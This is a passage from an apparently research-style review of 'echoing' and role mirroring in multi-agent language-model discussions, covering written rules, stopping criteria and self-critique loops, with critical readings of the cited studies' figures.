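That figure is not directly comparable with the much higher rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the researchers left out the Gemini 2.5 models, which had trouble using tools and the required format together. The form probably helped models such as GPT-4o, which had often failed in car sales. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 seldom lost their roles even without the form, and the researchers give no average in the text for the same 24 configurations before the change.

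The form may help because of the order of its fields. The model describes its role immediately before it writes the message, so the description is the most recent text in its context. Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried adding a reminder of the agent's role to the end of its own previous message every few turns, but this worked badly. Agents copied the reminder into their new messages, and one customer agent did so just after confirming a booking as if it were the hotel.

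A similar form to reduce echoing might require the model to state its new claim before writing the rest of the message. The program could compare that claim with earlier ones and request another if it matched. A model might still enter a paraphrase, or invent an irrelevant claim to pass the check, so the test would need to measure relevance too.

Chun and Ahmed studied which kinds of content in an agent's messages the other agents need. They sorted the sentences into answers, reasoning, checks of the reasoning, references to another agent's message, and statements that nothing had changed. GPT-4o did most of the labelling, and its labels matched human labels 92 percent of the time. Chun and Ahmed then reran the discussions, removing one kind of content from the messages each time.

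Without the reasoning, 5.7 percent of problems changed from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 4.8 percent without the references. Without the answers, more problems changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, perhaps because agents could no longer adopt a partner's answer without working through the problem. A designer could therefore pass on each agent's reasoning but hide its conclusion until everyone has replied.

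The results for individual systems are harder to interpret. In one case, removing checks supposedly added 24.47 to an accuracy of 79.76 percent, which would bring it above 100 percent if the increase were in percentage points. The changes may be relative, but that doesn't explain another result. In one mathematics group, statements that nothing had changed appeared in 0.05 percent of messages, yet removing them supposedly improved accuracy by 35 percent. Removing statements that rare could hardly improve accuracy that much across a whole benchmark, so these figures are a poor basis for designing a discussion.

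Chun and Ahmed then tested a method, CARA, that requires every agent to include reasoning and a check of its answer, and every agent after the first to refer to an earlier message. If a reply lacks any of these, the program sends it back, up to three times. They applied CARA to two groups of problems: those that the agents had solved until the researchers removed some content, and those that the agents had failed both with and without that content.

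CARA recovered up to 86 percent of the first group, but the agents had already solved those problems under normal conditions, so this is no improvement on an ordinary discussion. The second group is a better test. On mathematics, average recovery in that group was 30 percent for the code version of Qwen and 18.5 percent for the instruction version. On programming problems, it was 4.4 percent for the code version and 12.4 percent for the instruction version. Some of these recoveries could have come from simply trying again. Chun and Ahmed also did not apply CARA to problems that the agents were already solving, so they did not test whether it would spoil correct answers.

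CARA's requirements could encourage or discourage echoing. Chun and Ahmed define each step of reasoning as introducing new information, but the program doesn't check whether another agent has already supplied it. An agent could meet every requirement without adding a claim, by restating its partner's argument, confirming that it is correct and mentioning the partner. Requiring agents to challenge or extend a particular point when they mention a partner would make this harder.

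### When the discussion stops

Models often have little to add after their first few messages. Nguyen and colleagues found that most kinds of debate improved accuracy mainly in the early rounds, and that extra rounds sometimes reduced it slightly. Extra rounds also use more tokens. In tests that Liu, Yao and colleagues ran with Qwen2.5 32B, an ordinary debate used an average of 6,111 tokens per question and got 79.0 percent right. Having one model answer several times and taking the most common answer used 1,376 tokens and got 78.1 percent right.

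In *HCP-MAD*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to stop a debate as soon as it is no longer useful. Two different models, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, first answer independently. If they agree, the program accepts their answer without a debate. Liu and colleagues report that more than 75 percent of the answers accepted this way were correct. The two models can still agree on a wrong answer, but a debate might not have corrected it either.

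If the models disagree, they criticise each other's reasoning and answer again. The program ends the debate when they agree, when they reach a maximum number of rounds, or when it detects one of two loops. Suppose one model answers A and the other answers B:

- In a swap, each model adopts the other's answer, so AB becomes BA and then AB again.
- In a deadlock, both models keep their own answers, so AB stays AB.

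The program counts how many times in a row each loop's pattern occurs. When either count reaches two, the program ends the debate and asks more models to vote. Some of them answer from scratch, but more of them read a summary of the debate first.

These rules track answers, so they don't detect echoing. Two deadlocked models might still be producing new arguments each time. If one model instead copies its partner's answer, the two appear to agree, and the program stops and accepts the copied answer. Agreement between independent first answers is therefore better evidence than agreement later in the debate, when each model has seen the other's answer.

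An open discussion about the four-day week has no single answer to track, so the program could end it after several consecutive messages with a low share of new content. The program should compare each message with the whole discussion so far, in case the models are alternating between two wordings of a claim. It should also allow for a message that only asks a question, which may contain no new claim but can lead to one.

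Luo and Laban use a model to decide when to end their client conversations. It reads the last few messages and ends the conversation if the client signals closure, such as by saying thanks, without asking a question or raising a new problem. This could prevent the long exchanges of gratitude that Ko and Geiping observed. It would be less effective against echoing, because the model is instructed to continue while the client still seems worried. A client that keeps restating the same worry could keep the conversation going until the limit of 25 turns per agent.

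## Whether written rules against echoing work

The simplest remedy for echoing is a written rule against it. The rule becomes part of the context, usually near the top, but doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the tendencies that produce echoes remain. The rule only shifts the probabilities of the next tokens, and the partner's message shifts them too, making its own words more likely.

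A rule that lowers the probability of an echo will still fail sometimes. Suppose a model with such a rule echoes in 10 percent of its turns, and each turn is independent of the others. The chance of at least one echo in 20 turns would then be 88 percent.

### A rule against drifting into the partner's role

No published study appears to have compared discussions with and without a rule against restating the previous message. Bian and colleagues told their simulated speakers to stay silent if they would only repeat something, but this doesn't show what the instruction changed. The closest test is of role mirroring, in the negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran. They compared three descriptions of each agent's role. For the hotel customer, these were:

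- **Minimal:** "You are a customer agent booking a hotel room."
- **Behavioural:** the agent should also act as someone who needs a room and wants the best value within its constraints.
- **Identity boundary:** the agent also represents "the customer's interests only", is not responsible for the hotel's "business success, revenue, or occupancy goals", and should focus on getting the best booking.

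Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate stayed high, at 64 to 73 percent, across the three prompts. The researchers describe the OpenAI models' responses as mixed and the improvements overall as modest. They conclude that better prompts can reduce role mirroring but can't eliminate it.

That seems right for these prompts, but a stricter rule might do better. The longest version describes the agent's responsibilities but never forbids it to talk like a hotel. The rest of the customer's instructions may also have made the prompt less effective. They described the customer as having "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which a hotel would have, and mentioned a commission. They also described it as booking for a human, while the full text of the identity-boundary prompt described it as booking for itself.

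Reasoning before replying made little difference. Models that reasoned lost their roles in 32.8 percent of negotiations, against 37.7 percent for those that didn't, and more reasoning effort brought no further improvement. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the assigned role. The instruction was in the context throughout, but the models seldom used it to check their replies.

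### How a rule loses its influence

A rule at the top of the context may have less effect as the conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) by having two copies of a model talk for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as to reply joyfully or in French. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and used a program to score how well the answer followed the instruction.

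In 200 conversations between copies of Llama 2 Chat 70B, the agents gradually stopped following their own instructions. They also began to follow their partner's instructions, though they had seen only the messages the partner wrote under them. A model that follows a rule against echoing could therefore start echoing if its partner does. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these results are better evidence that models can stop following their instructions than of how quickly current models do so.

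Li and colleagues suspected that the models attended less to the system prompt as other text accumulated. In one attention head of a smaller Llama model, the prompt's share of attention stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a message, then dropped when the partner's next message arrived. They tried raising that share from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32. They also tried repeating the system prompt, visible only to the model, before some of the partner's messages. Both methods kept the model closer to its instructions. Repetition worked better late in the conversation, but it used up a lot of the context.

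Shekkizhar and colleagues' role reminders probably failed because they appeared inside the agent's own messages, which gave it an example to copy. Li and colleagues kept their reminders outside the agent's messages. The studies differ in other ways, but it seems safer to put a reminder about echoing just before the partner's message than inside the agent's own.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, looked for fading inside the model. The experiment put two different prompts before the same passage of human-written text and measured how far apart the model's internal states were at each point in the passage. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as

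difference ∝ t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. When the text becomes ten times as long, the difference therefore falls to between 20 and 28 percent of its earlier size.

The models were small, and a smaller internal difference doesn't necessarily mean that a model breaks the rule. Using the same passage after both prompts also leaves out the effect of a model's own earlier messages. In a discussion, a model that has followed a rule for five turns has five examples of its own to imitate, which can help it keep following the rule, while one that echoes from the start has examples of echoing. Xiang also found that increasing attention to an instruction made models follow it better but led them to repeat it.

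Other instructions can weaken a rule from the first turn. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 on writing code under various style rules. When the only rule was a limit on characters per line, they succeeded 99 and 97 percent of the time. When the prompt added five other rules, they met all six only 20 and 2 percent of the time. A model that independently meets each of six rules 95 percent of the time would meet all six only 74 percent of the time, so some decline is unavoidable. The much larger falls suggest that the rules interfered with each other, unless one of the added rules was very hard by itself.

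Newer and stronger models can follow more rules, but they still have a limit. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, in which 20 models had to include between 10 and 500 specified keywords. The strongest models performed steadily up to some number of keywords and then declined sharply. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) also reports that compliance falls sharply as requirements accumulate, but that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restores it to between 90 and 100 percent.

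A discussion prompt usually has far fewer than 500 rules, so direct conflict between rules may matter more than their number. An instruction to acknowledge other speakers encourages some restatement, and so does a minimum length if the model has only one short point to make.

### Banning words

A prohibition has to mention what it prohibits, which might make the model more likely to write it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5 7B with 2,500 questions that each had one obvious single-word answer, such as the capital of France. The model answered each question with no restriction and with an instruction not to use the obvious word. Rana fitted the chance of a violation to P₀, the word's probability without the ban:

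chance of violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

This gives about 5 percent for a word the model would almost never have used, 17 percent when P₀ is 0.5, and 45 percent for a word it was nearly certain to use. Results for individual questions varied widely around the curve.

The ban sometimes backfired. The obvious word had a probability below 0.2 in 1,004 questions. In 62 of these, the model's top answer under the ban contained the banned word, whose probability had risen by an average of 0.41. But across all the questions, the ban raised the word's probability in only 27 percent of failures, and in 13 percent of successes. In most failures, the ban lowered the probability, but not enough. For likely words (P₀ of at least 0.8), it lowered the probability by 0.90 on average when it worked and by 0.19 when it failed.

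Rana suggests wording instructions without the unwanted word, but the experiment compared a ban only with no instruction, so it did not test this advice. Priming by the instruction may matter less for echoing, because "Do not repeat others" contains none of speaker A's words, and all of them are already in the context. A's message is the greater difficulty because it makes its own words likelier, and Rana's bans failed most often on likely words.

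Bans work better when the model has other ways to answer. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), models played Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using certain related words. The prompt also banned words with the same root as a forbidden one. The table shows how many of the descriptions followed the rules across 194 cards.

| Model | No ban in the prompt | Ban in the prompt |
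|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | – | 97.4% |

Rana's model had to give a one-word answer when the natural one was forbidden, whereas these models could write up to 30 words. Reasoning also helped far more here than in the negotiations. One likely explanation is that a model can check a draft against a short list of forbidden words, but has no such list for checking whether it sounds like a hotel.

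When gpt-oss-20b reasoned, its few remaining violations were all related forms of the forbidden words. More importantly, a successful Taboo player conveys an idea without its usual vocabulary, so a model that applied the same skill to a rule against repeating its partner's words could follow the rule perfectly and still echo its partner by paraphrasing.

### Three rules for the school-week discussion

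Suppose speaker B gets one of three rules before replying to A about the four-day week. Nobody has tested these rules on echoing, so the effects described below are predictions.

| Rule | What a program can check | How an echo could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not repeat others" | Shared words and phrases, easily. Shared meaning, only by testing for entailment | B puts A's point about childcare in new words |
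| "Add one claim nobody has made" | Whether at least one claim doesn't follow from earlier messages | B restates all of A's points and adds one of its own |
| "If you have none, say so in five words" | The length of the message, and whether every longer message has a new claim | B mistakes its summary for a new claim |

The rule "Do not repeat others" would probably remove B's word-for-word echo about childcare but be less effective against the paraphrase about country schools. It could also prevent useful repetition, such as the mention of bus savings in the better reply.

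The rule "Add one claim nobody has made" gives the model something to produce instead of something to avoid. But B's original reply follows this rule with its sentence about school lunches and is still an echo. Adding a limit of one sentence about earlier messages would rule out such replies, and a program could check that limit.

Adding "if you have none, say so in five words" lets a model without a new claim avoid inventing one. B could write "I have nothing to add", and a program can count the words. It is harder to check whether B really had nothing to add. One way would be to ask B again without this option and see whether it makes a relevant new claim.

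An easy way out can also do harm if agents use it to hold back objections. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) presents a model of group discussion which predicts that talking brings no benefit once agents withhold dissent more often than a critical rate. The paper also finds that instructions affect how often agents withhold dissent. The rule could therefore count a reason for disagreeing as a new claim.

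*Speak for Me* (2026) describes a more detailed version of these rules, used in a system that takes part in meetings as someone's delegate. Using a separate prompt, a model compares each possible remark with the meeting's key points, the recent transcript and the delegate's own earlier remarks, looking for the "same claim, different wording". The delegate then drops any remark that is fully redundant or that only acknowledges a point others have dealt with. This covers paraphrases, but the prompt also suggests openings such as "Building on what X said", which could introduce more restatement.

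### Instructions to cooperate or attack

Designers often try to make a debate more productive by changing its tone. Qian (2026), *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three recent models discuss 50 questions from international opinion surveys. Some turns had a friendly instruction to look for common ground, build on reasonable points and concede readily. Others had a hostile instruction to "stress-test every position, including your own", look for weaknesses and agree only when genuinely convinced. The rest had no instruction about tone.

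Each model labelled how far its reply agreed with the message it was answering. The table shows the results for debates between two members.

| Pair | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, no tone | Strong agreement, hostile | Leaning towards disagreement, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Different GPT-5.6 models | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 23.0% |
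| Two of GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 43.7% |

Across all the groups, including those of three, strong agreement ranged from 70.7 to 96.3 percent under the friendly instruction and from 9.5 to 19.3 percent under the hostile one. A separate judge that read only the messages gave the same label in 82 to 92 percent of cases, so the instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how they labelled it. Written instructions can therefore have a large effect on a conversation. But without any instruction about tone, the models agreed almost as often as when they were told to be friendly. Under the hostile instruction, copies of one model mostly agreed with reservations rather than disagreeing.

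Between 92.2 and 96.6 percent of the models' final answers to the survey questions matched their initial ones. Qian then privately told one model in a mixed pair to oppose its partner's conclusion. The partner leaned towards disagreement in 76.0 percent of its replies, up from 25.7 percent, but changed its answer only 7.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent without the forced opposition. These questions have no correct answer, so keeping an opinion isn't a failure, but the result shows that an instruction can produce more argument with little effect on what the models conclude.

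Qian measured agreement, but a message can disagree with another and still restate most of it. In a debate about whether university matters more for boys than for girls, Terra and Inkling both had the hostile instruction. Terra opened by restating Inkling's central claim and calling it persuasive. Inkling opened by summarising Terra's position and its two qualifications, then said it would "stress-test them adversarially", a phrase taken from its instructions. Both went on to make new points, so neither message was an echo overall, but the instruction to attack the other speaker's view did not stop either from first explaining it back.

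Another persistent habit appears in the negotiations of Shekkizhar and colleagues. In two examples, Gemini models playing the hotel's customer asked the hotel whether there was anything else they could assist it with. A third customer asked something similar just before it copied out the reminder that it was a customer. The question doesn't appear in the hotel messages quoted before it, so it probably comes from the models' training as assistants rather than from copying. Banning that exact sentence might well remove it, since such bans worked well in Taboo, but the model could still offer the hotel help in other words.

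## Whether self-critique removes the echo

A written rule has to work while the model is producing its message. Self-critique gives the model a second chance, because it can read a finished draft and change it before anyone else sees it. In a discussion, the loop could work like this:

1. The model writes a draft, and the program keeps it out of the shared transcript.
2. The same model, or a copy with its own instructions, reads the draft alongside the earlier messages and reports any echo it finds.
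3. If it reports an echo, the model receives the criticism and writes a new version.
4. The program adds the new version to the transcript or sends it back for another round, up to some limit.

For self-critique to remove an echo, the model has to be able to see an echo in another speaker's text, see one in its own draft, and write a message without one. A model might be able to do some of these and not others, so it makes sense to test them separately. We could show speaker B's reply about the four-day week to the model twice, first under another speaker's name and then as the model's own draft. If it found the echo less often in the second case, the apparent author would be the likely reason. To test the writing alone, we could tell the model exactly which sentences restate speaker A and ask for a new version, so the result wouldn't depend on whether it could find the echo itself.

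### Counting what the model notices and fixes

Suppose a model writes 100 drafts that people have labelled as echoes. When asked to check them, it identifies 80 as echoes, and after revision 48 of those 80 no longer echo. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two rates combine:

recognition rate = 80 / 100 = 80%

repair rate = 48 / 80 = 60%

overall success = 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%

The other 52 echoes reach the discussion. The model didn't recognise 20 of them, and it recognised 32 but failed to remove them. Perfect recognition with the same repair rate would raise overall success to 60 percent, while perfect repair with the same recognition rate would raise it to 80 percent. Working on the revision step would therefore be better in this example, but we couldn't tell that from the overall figure of 48 percent alone.

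The loop can also create echoes. Suppose the model writes another 100 drafts that are fine, wrongly flags 20 of them and, in revising them, turns six into echoes, perhaps by adding a polite summary of A's message. The discussion now contains 58 echoes instead of 100, a net reduction of 42 rather than 48. A study should report false alarms as well as the recognition rate, because a model that called every draft an echo would have a recognition rate of 100 percent.

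Some repairs might have happened without the criticism. Replies vary between attempts, so if the model wrote a new draft for each of the 80 it had flagged, without using its criticism, perhaps 20 would not echo. Criticism would then account for only 28 of the 48 repairs. People or a separate judge also need to check whether each echo is gone, because a model that misses the echo in its revision would count it as repaired.

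Comparing the wording of a draft and its revision isn't enough to tell whether self-critique removed the echo. B's draft about the school week had five sentences, and only the one about lunches was new. One possible revision is "Pupils who rely on school lunches would lose a meal every week", which raises the new-content share from 0.2 to 1. Another is "Fewer bus runs and a cold boiler would trim the budget. Rural posts would be easier to fill. Somebody still has to mind the children while their parents work. The task is to weigh those gains against that cost. And some pupils would miss a school lunch." This second revision rewords almost everything, but its new-content share is still 0.2.

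### What models can correct without help

No published study appears to measure how often self-critique repairs echoes. The nearest evidence concerns wrong answers, faulty software commands and poor tutoring, and it may underestimate how well self-critique works on echoes. Correcting a wrong answer may require knowledge the model lacks, whereas a model can find an echo by comparing two texts in its context and delete it without extra knowledge. Deletion won't help, however, if the model can't generate anything new to say.

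*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through verbal feedback, credits *Self-Refine* (Madaan and colleagues, 2023) with formalising the loop in which one model drafts, criticises and revises. Self-Refine produced substantial gains across a range of generation tasks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that models did not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback.

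These results are compatible, because most readers would accept several different improvements to a text, while a sum has one right answer. Removing an echo is partly editing and partly reasoning. B can cut a restated sentence, but if the whole message restates A, B has to think of an objection or a missing fact, and criticising the message as repetitive doesn't supply one.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models correct some errors in a user's message but leave the same errors alone in their own output. If the same is true of echoes, a model could find every echo in a transcript of other speakers and still miss its own. A recognition rate measured on other people's messages would then overstate how often the model recognises its own echoes, so the test has to use the model's own drafts.

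A model can also fail to benefit from judging its own finished work, even after training in judging. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (4 billion parameters) partly to decide whether programs were correct. The model then wrote ten solutions to each problem in a coding test and judged each solution 64 times. Selecting, for each problem, the solution it most often called correct brought no improvement.

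The model in that experiment only selected programs and never revised them. Choosing among ten programs can help only when some are right and others wrong, which limits how much the model could have gained. Still, a large number of votes would have cancelled out random mistakes in judging, so the mistakes that remained were probably consistent. Ruan and colleagues point out that the model saw only the finished program and not the working behind it.

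The equivalent for echoing would be to have the model write ten replies and post the one that adds most to the discussion. This might work better than it did for code, because the model can check for an echo by comparing a draft with the previous message, while checking a program requires knowing what it does when it runs. Selection also avoids asking the model to repair a bad draft. It would fail if all ten drafts made the same points, which is a real risk when a model has strong habits on a topic.

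### When correction is easier than detection

If models could recognise their mistakes but not fix them, their scores for detection should be well above their scores for correction. *CriticTool* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for tool calls, which are requests a model makes to outside software, such as a database search. Each test contains a series of calls, and the last one may be wrong because, for instance, the model chose an unsuitable tool or passed it a wrong value. The researchers scored whether models noticed the error and whether they could produce the right call.

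| Model | Noticed whether there was an error | Corrected the tool | Corrected the values passed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 86.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 81.6% | 84.9% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.1% | 82.6% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.8% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.4% | 73.8% | 65.2% |

Only some of these models showed the expected pattern of noticing errors better than they corrected them. Llama 3.1 8B did, but GPT-4o was slightly better at correcting errors, and Llama 3 8B had the largest gap in favour of correcting. A model may therefore be able to correct an error without being able to say what it was.

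Huang and colleagues scored detection and correction separately, so the table doesn't show how often GPT-4o fixed an error after noticing it. The models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o wrote many of the errors by imitating common mistakes, so a model was often correcting a mistake it would not have made itself. The context also included the software's response to the faulty call, which could provide a clue.

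Models did worse when errors arose during ordinary work. On four existing tests of tool use, GPT-4o recovered from 17 to 54 percent of errors. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap has two plausible explanations. Asking whether the last step was wrong is itself a hint, and models tend to make their own errors on the tasks they find hardest. An agent in a discussion would get the hint if its program always ran a check, but not if it had to decide when to check.

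### A tutor and its critic

The clearest case of criticism failing to remove a problem comes from a simulated philosophy class. *Geist in the Machine* (Magee, 2026) describes an AI tutor that teaches Hegel to a learner, also played by a model. The tutor drafts a reply, a separately prompted critic approves or criticises it, and the tutor writes a revision, in which it may ignore the criticism. The tutor models were DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3.0.

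Some tutors had a baseline prompt, and others had about 5,100 tokens of instructions to treat the learner as an independent thinker, build on what the learner had said and ask questions. Magee calls these instructions the recognition prompt, after Hegel's idea that people come to know themselves by being recognised by others. The prompt is unrelated to the recognition rate, so "learner-centred prompt" is a clearer name here.

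The study followed 232 pairs of consecutive review rounds in 56 dialogues:

| Critic's verdict on the two rounds | Baseline prompt | Learner-centred prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Criticised, then criticised again | 35 (61.4%) | 13 (7.4%) |
| Criticised, then approved | 4 (7.0%) | 63 (36.0%) |
| Approved, then criticised | 16 (28.1%) | 33 (18.9%) |
| Approved both times | 2 (3.5%) | 66 (37.7%) |
| All pairs | 57 | 175 |

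The 61.4 and 7.4 percent figures are shares of all pairs, including those in which the critic had approved the earlier version. When the critic had criticised the earlier version, it also criticised the next one in 35 of 39 cases (90 percent) under the baseline prompt and 13 of 76 (17 percent) under the learner-centred one. Magee describes these as the same problem recurring, but the counts seem to include any criticism followed by another, so the critic may sometimes have found a new fault after the tutor had fixed the old one.

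The third row resembles the echoes that a revision can introduce. Under the baseline prompt, the critic objected to 39 of the 57 earlier versions and 51 of the later ones, so the number of faulty replies apparently rose. Under the learner-centred prompt, that number fell from 76 to 46. Counting only repairs would have shown four successes for the baseline tutor and missed the 16 replies that went from approved to criticised.

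The gap between the prompts is large, but the tutor's willingness to take criticism may not be the only cause. The baseline group had only a third as many pairs as the learner-centred group. Each dialogue contributed about four pairs on average, and pairs from the same dialogue are probably alike, so the 232 pairs provide less evidence than 232 independent ones would. The researchers also dropped 69 critiques that a program couldn't read, all from the baseline group. The critic's instructions seem to have differed between the groups too. The learner-centred prompt also told the tutor to do many of the things the critic looked for, so those tutors had a better description of a good revision.

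The baseline tutor rewrote nearly everything in response to its critic but usually drew another objection, much as B could reword all five sentences and still be echoing. The study measured how much the text changed between draft and revision, from 0 for no change to 1 for completely different. The average was 0.90 for DeepSeek and 0.92 for Haiku with the baseline prompt, slightly higher than the 0.87 and 0.85 with the learner-centred prompt.

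The paper gives two explanations that don't fit together well. According to one passage, the learner-centred prompt makes the tutor receptive to criticism. According to a later one, the tutor complies under both prompts, and the learner-centred prompt mainly improves its first drafts. The amount of rewriting favours the later explanation. Models played the tutor, learner, critic and judges, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the companion paper reporting these results under Magee's direction. For these reasons, the study is useful for showing how criticism can fail but is a weak basis for predicting how often it would fail to remove echoes.

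### Thinking for longer before replying

Models that write out their reasoning could criticise a draft there, without a separate loop. The negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran give some idea of whether extra room to think is enough, although they measured role mirroring, not restating. Reasoning lowered the failure rate only slightly, and the amount of it made almost no difference:

| Reasoning effort | Negotiations with role mirroring |
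|---|---|
| None | 37.7% |
| Low | 32.7% |
| Medium | 32.8% |
| High | 32.9% |

The differences between low, medium and high are too small to mean anything, especially as different judge models agreed in only about 80 to 89 percent of cases. The five-point gap between reasoning and no reasoning is harder to interpret because the two groups contained different models. But Shekkizhar and colleagues also compared versions of the same model with and without reasoning, and again reasoning did not get rid of the problem.

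This doesn't show that self-critique fails, since the models weren't told to draft a reply, check whether it suited their role and revise it. More reasoning can help when a model uses it on the task itself. When Ruan and colleagues let their coding model reason for longer before it answered, its score rose from 59.0 to 62.0 percent, although judging its finished answers had not improved the score. For echoing, the instruction to compare the draft with earlier messages may therefore matter more than the amount of reasoning. A simple test would hold the reasoning limit fixed and add that instruction for half of the discussions.

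### Revising in private or announcing the habit

A model should normally keep its self-critique out of the discussion. If B notices that four of its five sentences restate A, it can cut those four and post only the one about school lunches. A model may instead post the criticism itself: "I notice that I have mostly been repeating your points. I'll try to bring in something new." This reply adds nothing about the four-day week, although it is accurate and sounds thoughtful.

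When B announces that it has been repeating A, the announcement can also distort the measurements. A simple count would treat it as a new claim, because nothing A wrote entails it, and would give the message a high share of new content. It's better to count claims about the topic separately from claims about the conversation. A model that announced 80 of its 100 echoes but changed none of them would have a recognition rate of 80 percent and a repair rate of zero.

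Posting the criticism also puts it in every speaker's context, where others can repeat it. Gemini, for example, paraphrased Claude Haiku's warning that the two might only be reinforcing a consensus. If a model revises its draft privately, the other speakers can't copy the faulty draft or the criticism because they never see either.

Acknowledging an echo openly is sometimes right because, unlike a promise to be more original, it can change what someone does next. If B has already posted an echo, a short correction could stop a reader from treating it as independent support for A's view. B could also say that the two speakers agree about costs and propose moving to a vote.

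### Giving the critic better evidence

The case for self-critique is stronger when the criticism comes from a better source than the model's own unaided review of its draft. Tayal and colleagues report that a separately trained critic improved reasoning more than a model's own criticism did, and infer that the quality of feedback is the main bottleneck. They also describe systems that give the model search results, error messages or the outcome of running its code, which may contain information it didn't have when it wrote its draft.

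A discussion program can produce a similar signal for echoes. It could split B's draft into claims and return each one that an earlier sentence already entails, along with that sentence. For example, it might tell B, "Your second sentence follows from A's remark about recruiting teachers." This is much more specific than asking B whether its draft is repetitive, but less dependable than running code, because a model has to judge entailment and will sometimes be wrong. Tayal and colleagues also warn that a model can receive accurate feedback and mistake the cause of the problem. B might decide that its wording was too close to A's and merely paraphrase, so the program would have to check the revision the same way.

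Even a critic without such a signal can improve the final text. In the tutoring study, another model scored the replies out of 100:

| Tutor model | Baseline, no critic | Baseline, with critic | Learner-centred, no critic | Learner-centred, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 | 79.5 |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 22.4 | 49.3 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

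With the baseline prompt, the critic raised every model's score, even though it still objected to most revisions. The learner-centred prompt alone raised scores more than the critic did, and with that prompt, the critic helped only Gemini. Part of the prompt's advantage may come from the scoring, because the judge rewarded some of the qualities the prompt asked for. It still seems sensible to improve the instructions for the first draft before introducing a critic, and then to measure what it adds.

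The kind of fault also matters. When the tutor's critic flagged vagueness, the complaint was gone in the next round 83.3 percent of the time. When it flagged that the tutor had redirected the learner without engaging with what they said, the complaint was gone 42.9 percent of the time. Magee gives no case counts with these percentages, which could come from as few as six cases for the first and seven for the second. It is still plausible that vagueness is easier to fix, since a tutor can make a vague sentence specific without rethinking its whole approach.

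Deleting a copied phrase or an opening such as "You're right that" should be a similarly easy edit. The reasoning model avoided forbidden words in Taboo, which suggests that current models can make such edits well. Self-critique may therefore remove most verbatim echoes but leave many paraphrase echoes. A study would have to report the repair rate for each kind separately to test this.

The program also needs a limit on revisions. Huang and colleagues expect a model to retry a failing software call a limited number of times, then skip that step or tell the user that it needs guidance. A speaker whose revisions keep echoing could likewise post nothing, or say briefly that it has nothing to add. Without a limit, the number of model calls grows quickly. In the tutor's system, two rejections meant five calls for a single reply: one for the draft, two for the reviews and two for the revisions.

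## Why recognising the habit may not remove it, and what training changes

A model can correctly recognise that its draft is an echo and then write another one. There are at least five plausible reasons: judging a draft may be easier than writing one, the judgement may come too late, the model's description of itself may have little effect on what it writes, the earlier draft may still be in the context for it to copy, or it may have nothing new to add. Several of these could be true at once, but they need different remedies. Nobody appears to have compared these explanations in a study of echoing, so most of the evidence comes from work on rhymes, arithmetic and games with buttons.

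### Judging may be easier than writing

A model may well be able to recognise an echo but fail to replace it. Recognition requires comparing two texts and answering yes or no. To write a replacement, the model has to find a relevant point that nobody has made and express it over dozens of tokens, while its partner's message keeps making the old points more likely.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between defining a concept and using it. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time, but when they had to use a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40 percent of the time both at writing an example and at editing one. In one case, GPT-4o explained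 the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

That case looks a lot like a model that recognises its echo but can't avoid it. The overall figures are less clear, because the models also misjudged about 28 percent of the examples they classified. Guessing would classify half the examples correctly but would almost never produce a sonnet, so we can't tell which task is easier by comparing 28 percent with 40 percent.

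Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then to judge their own text in a separate query. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted what it had set out to write in about 32 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in only about 2 percent. But DeepSeek-R1 had failed 39 percent of the writing tasks, so it may often have written a bad example and then approved it. Similarly, a model with too narrow an idea of an echo could write one and fail to recognise it, so the problem would not be habit alone.

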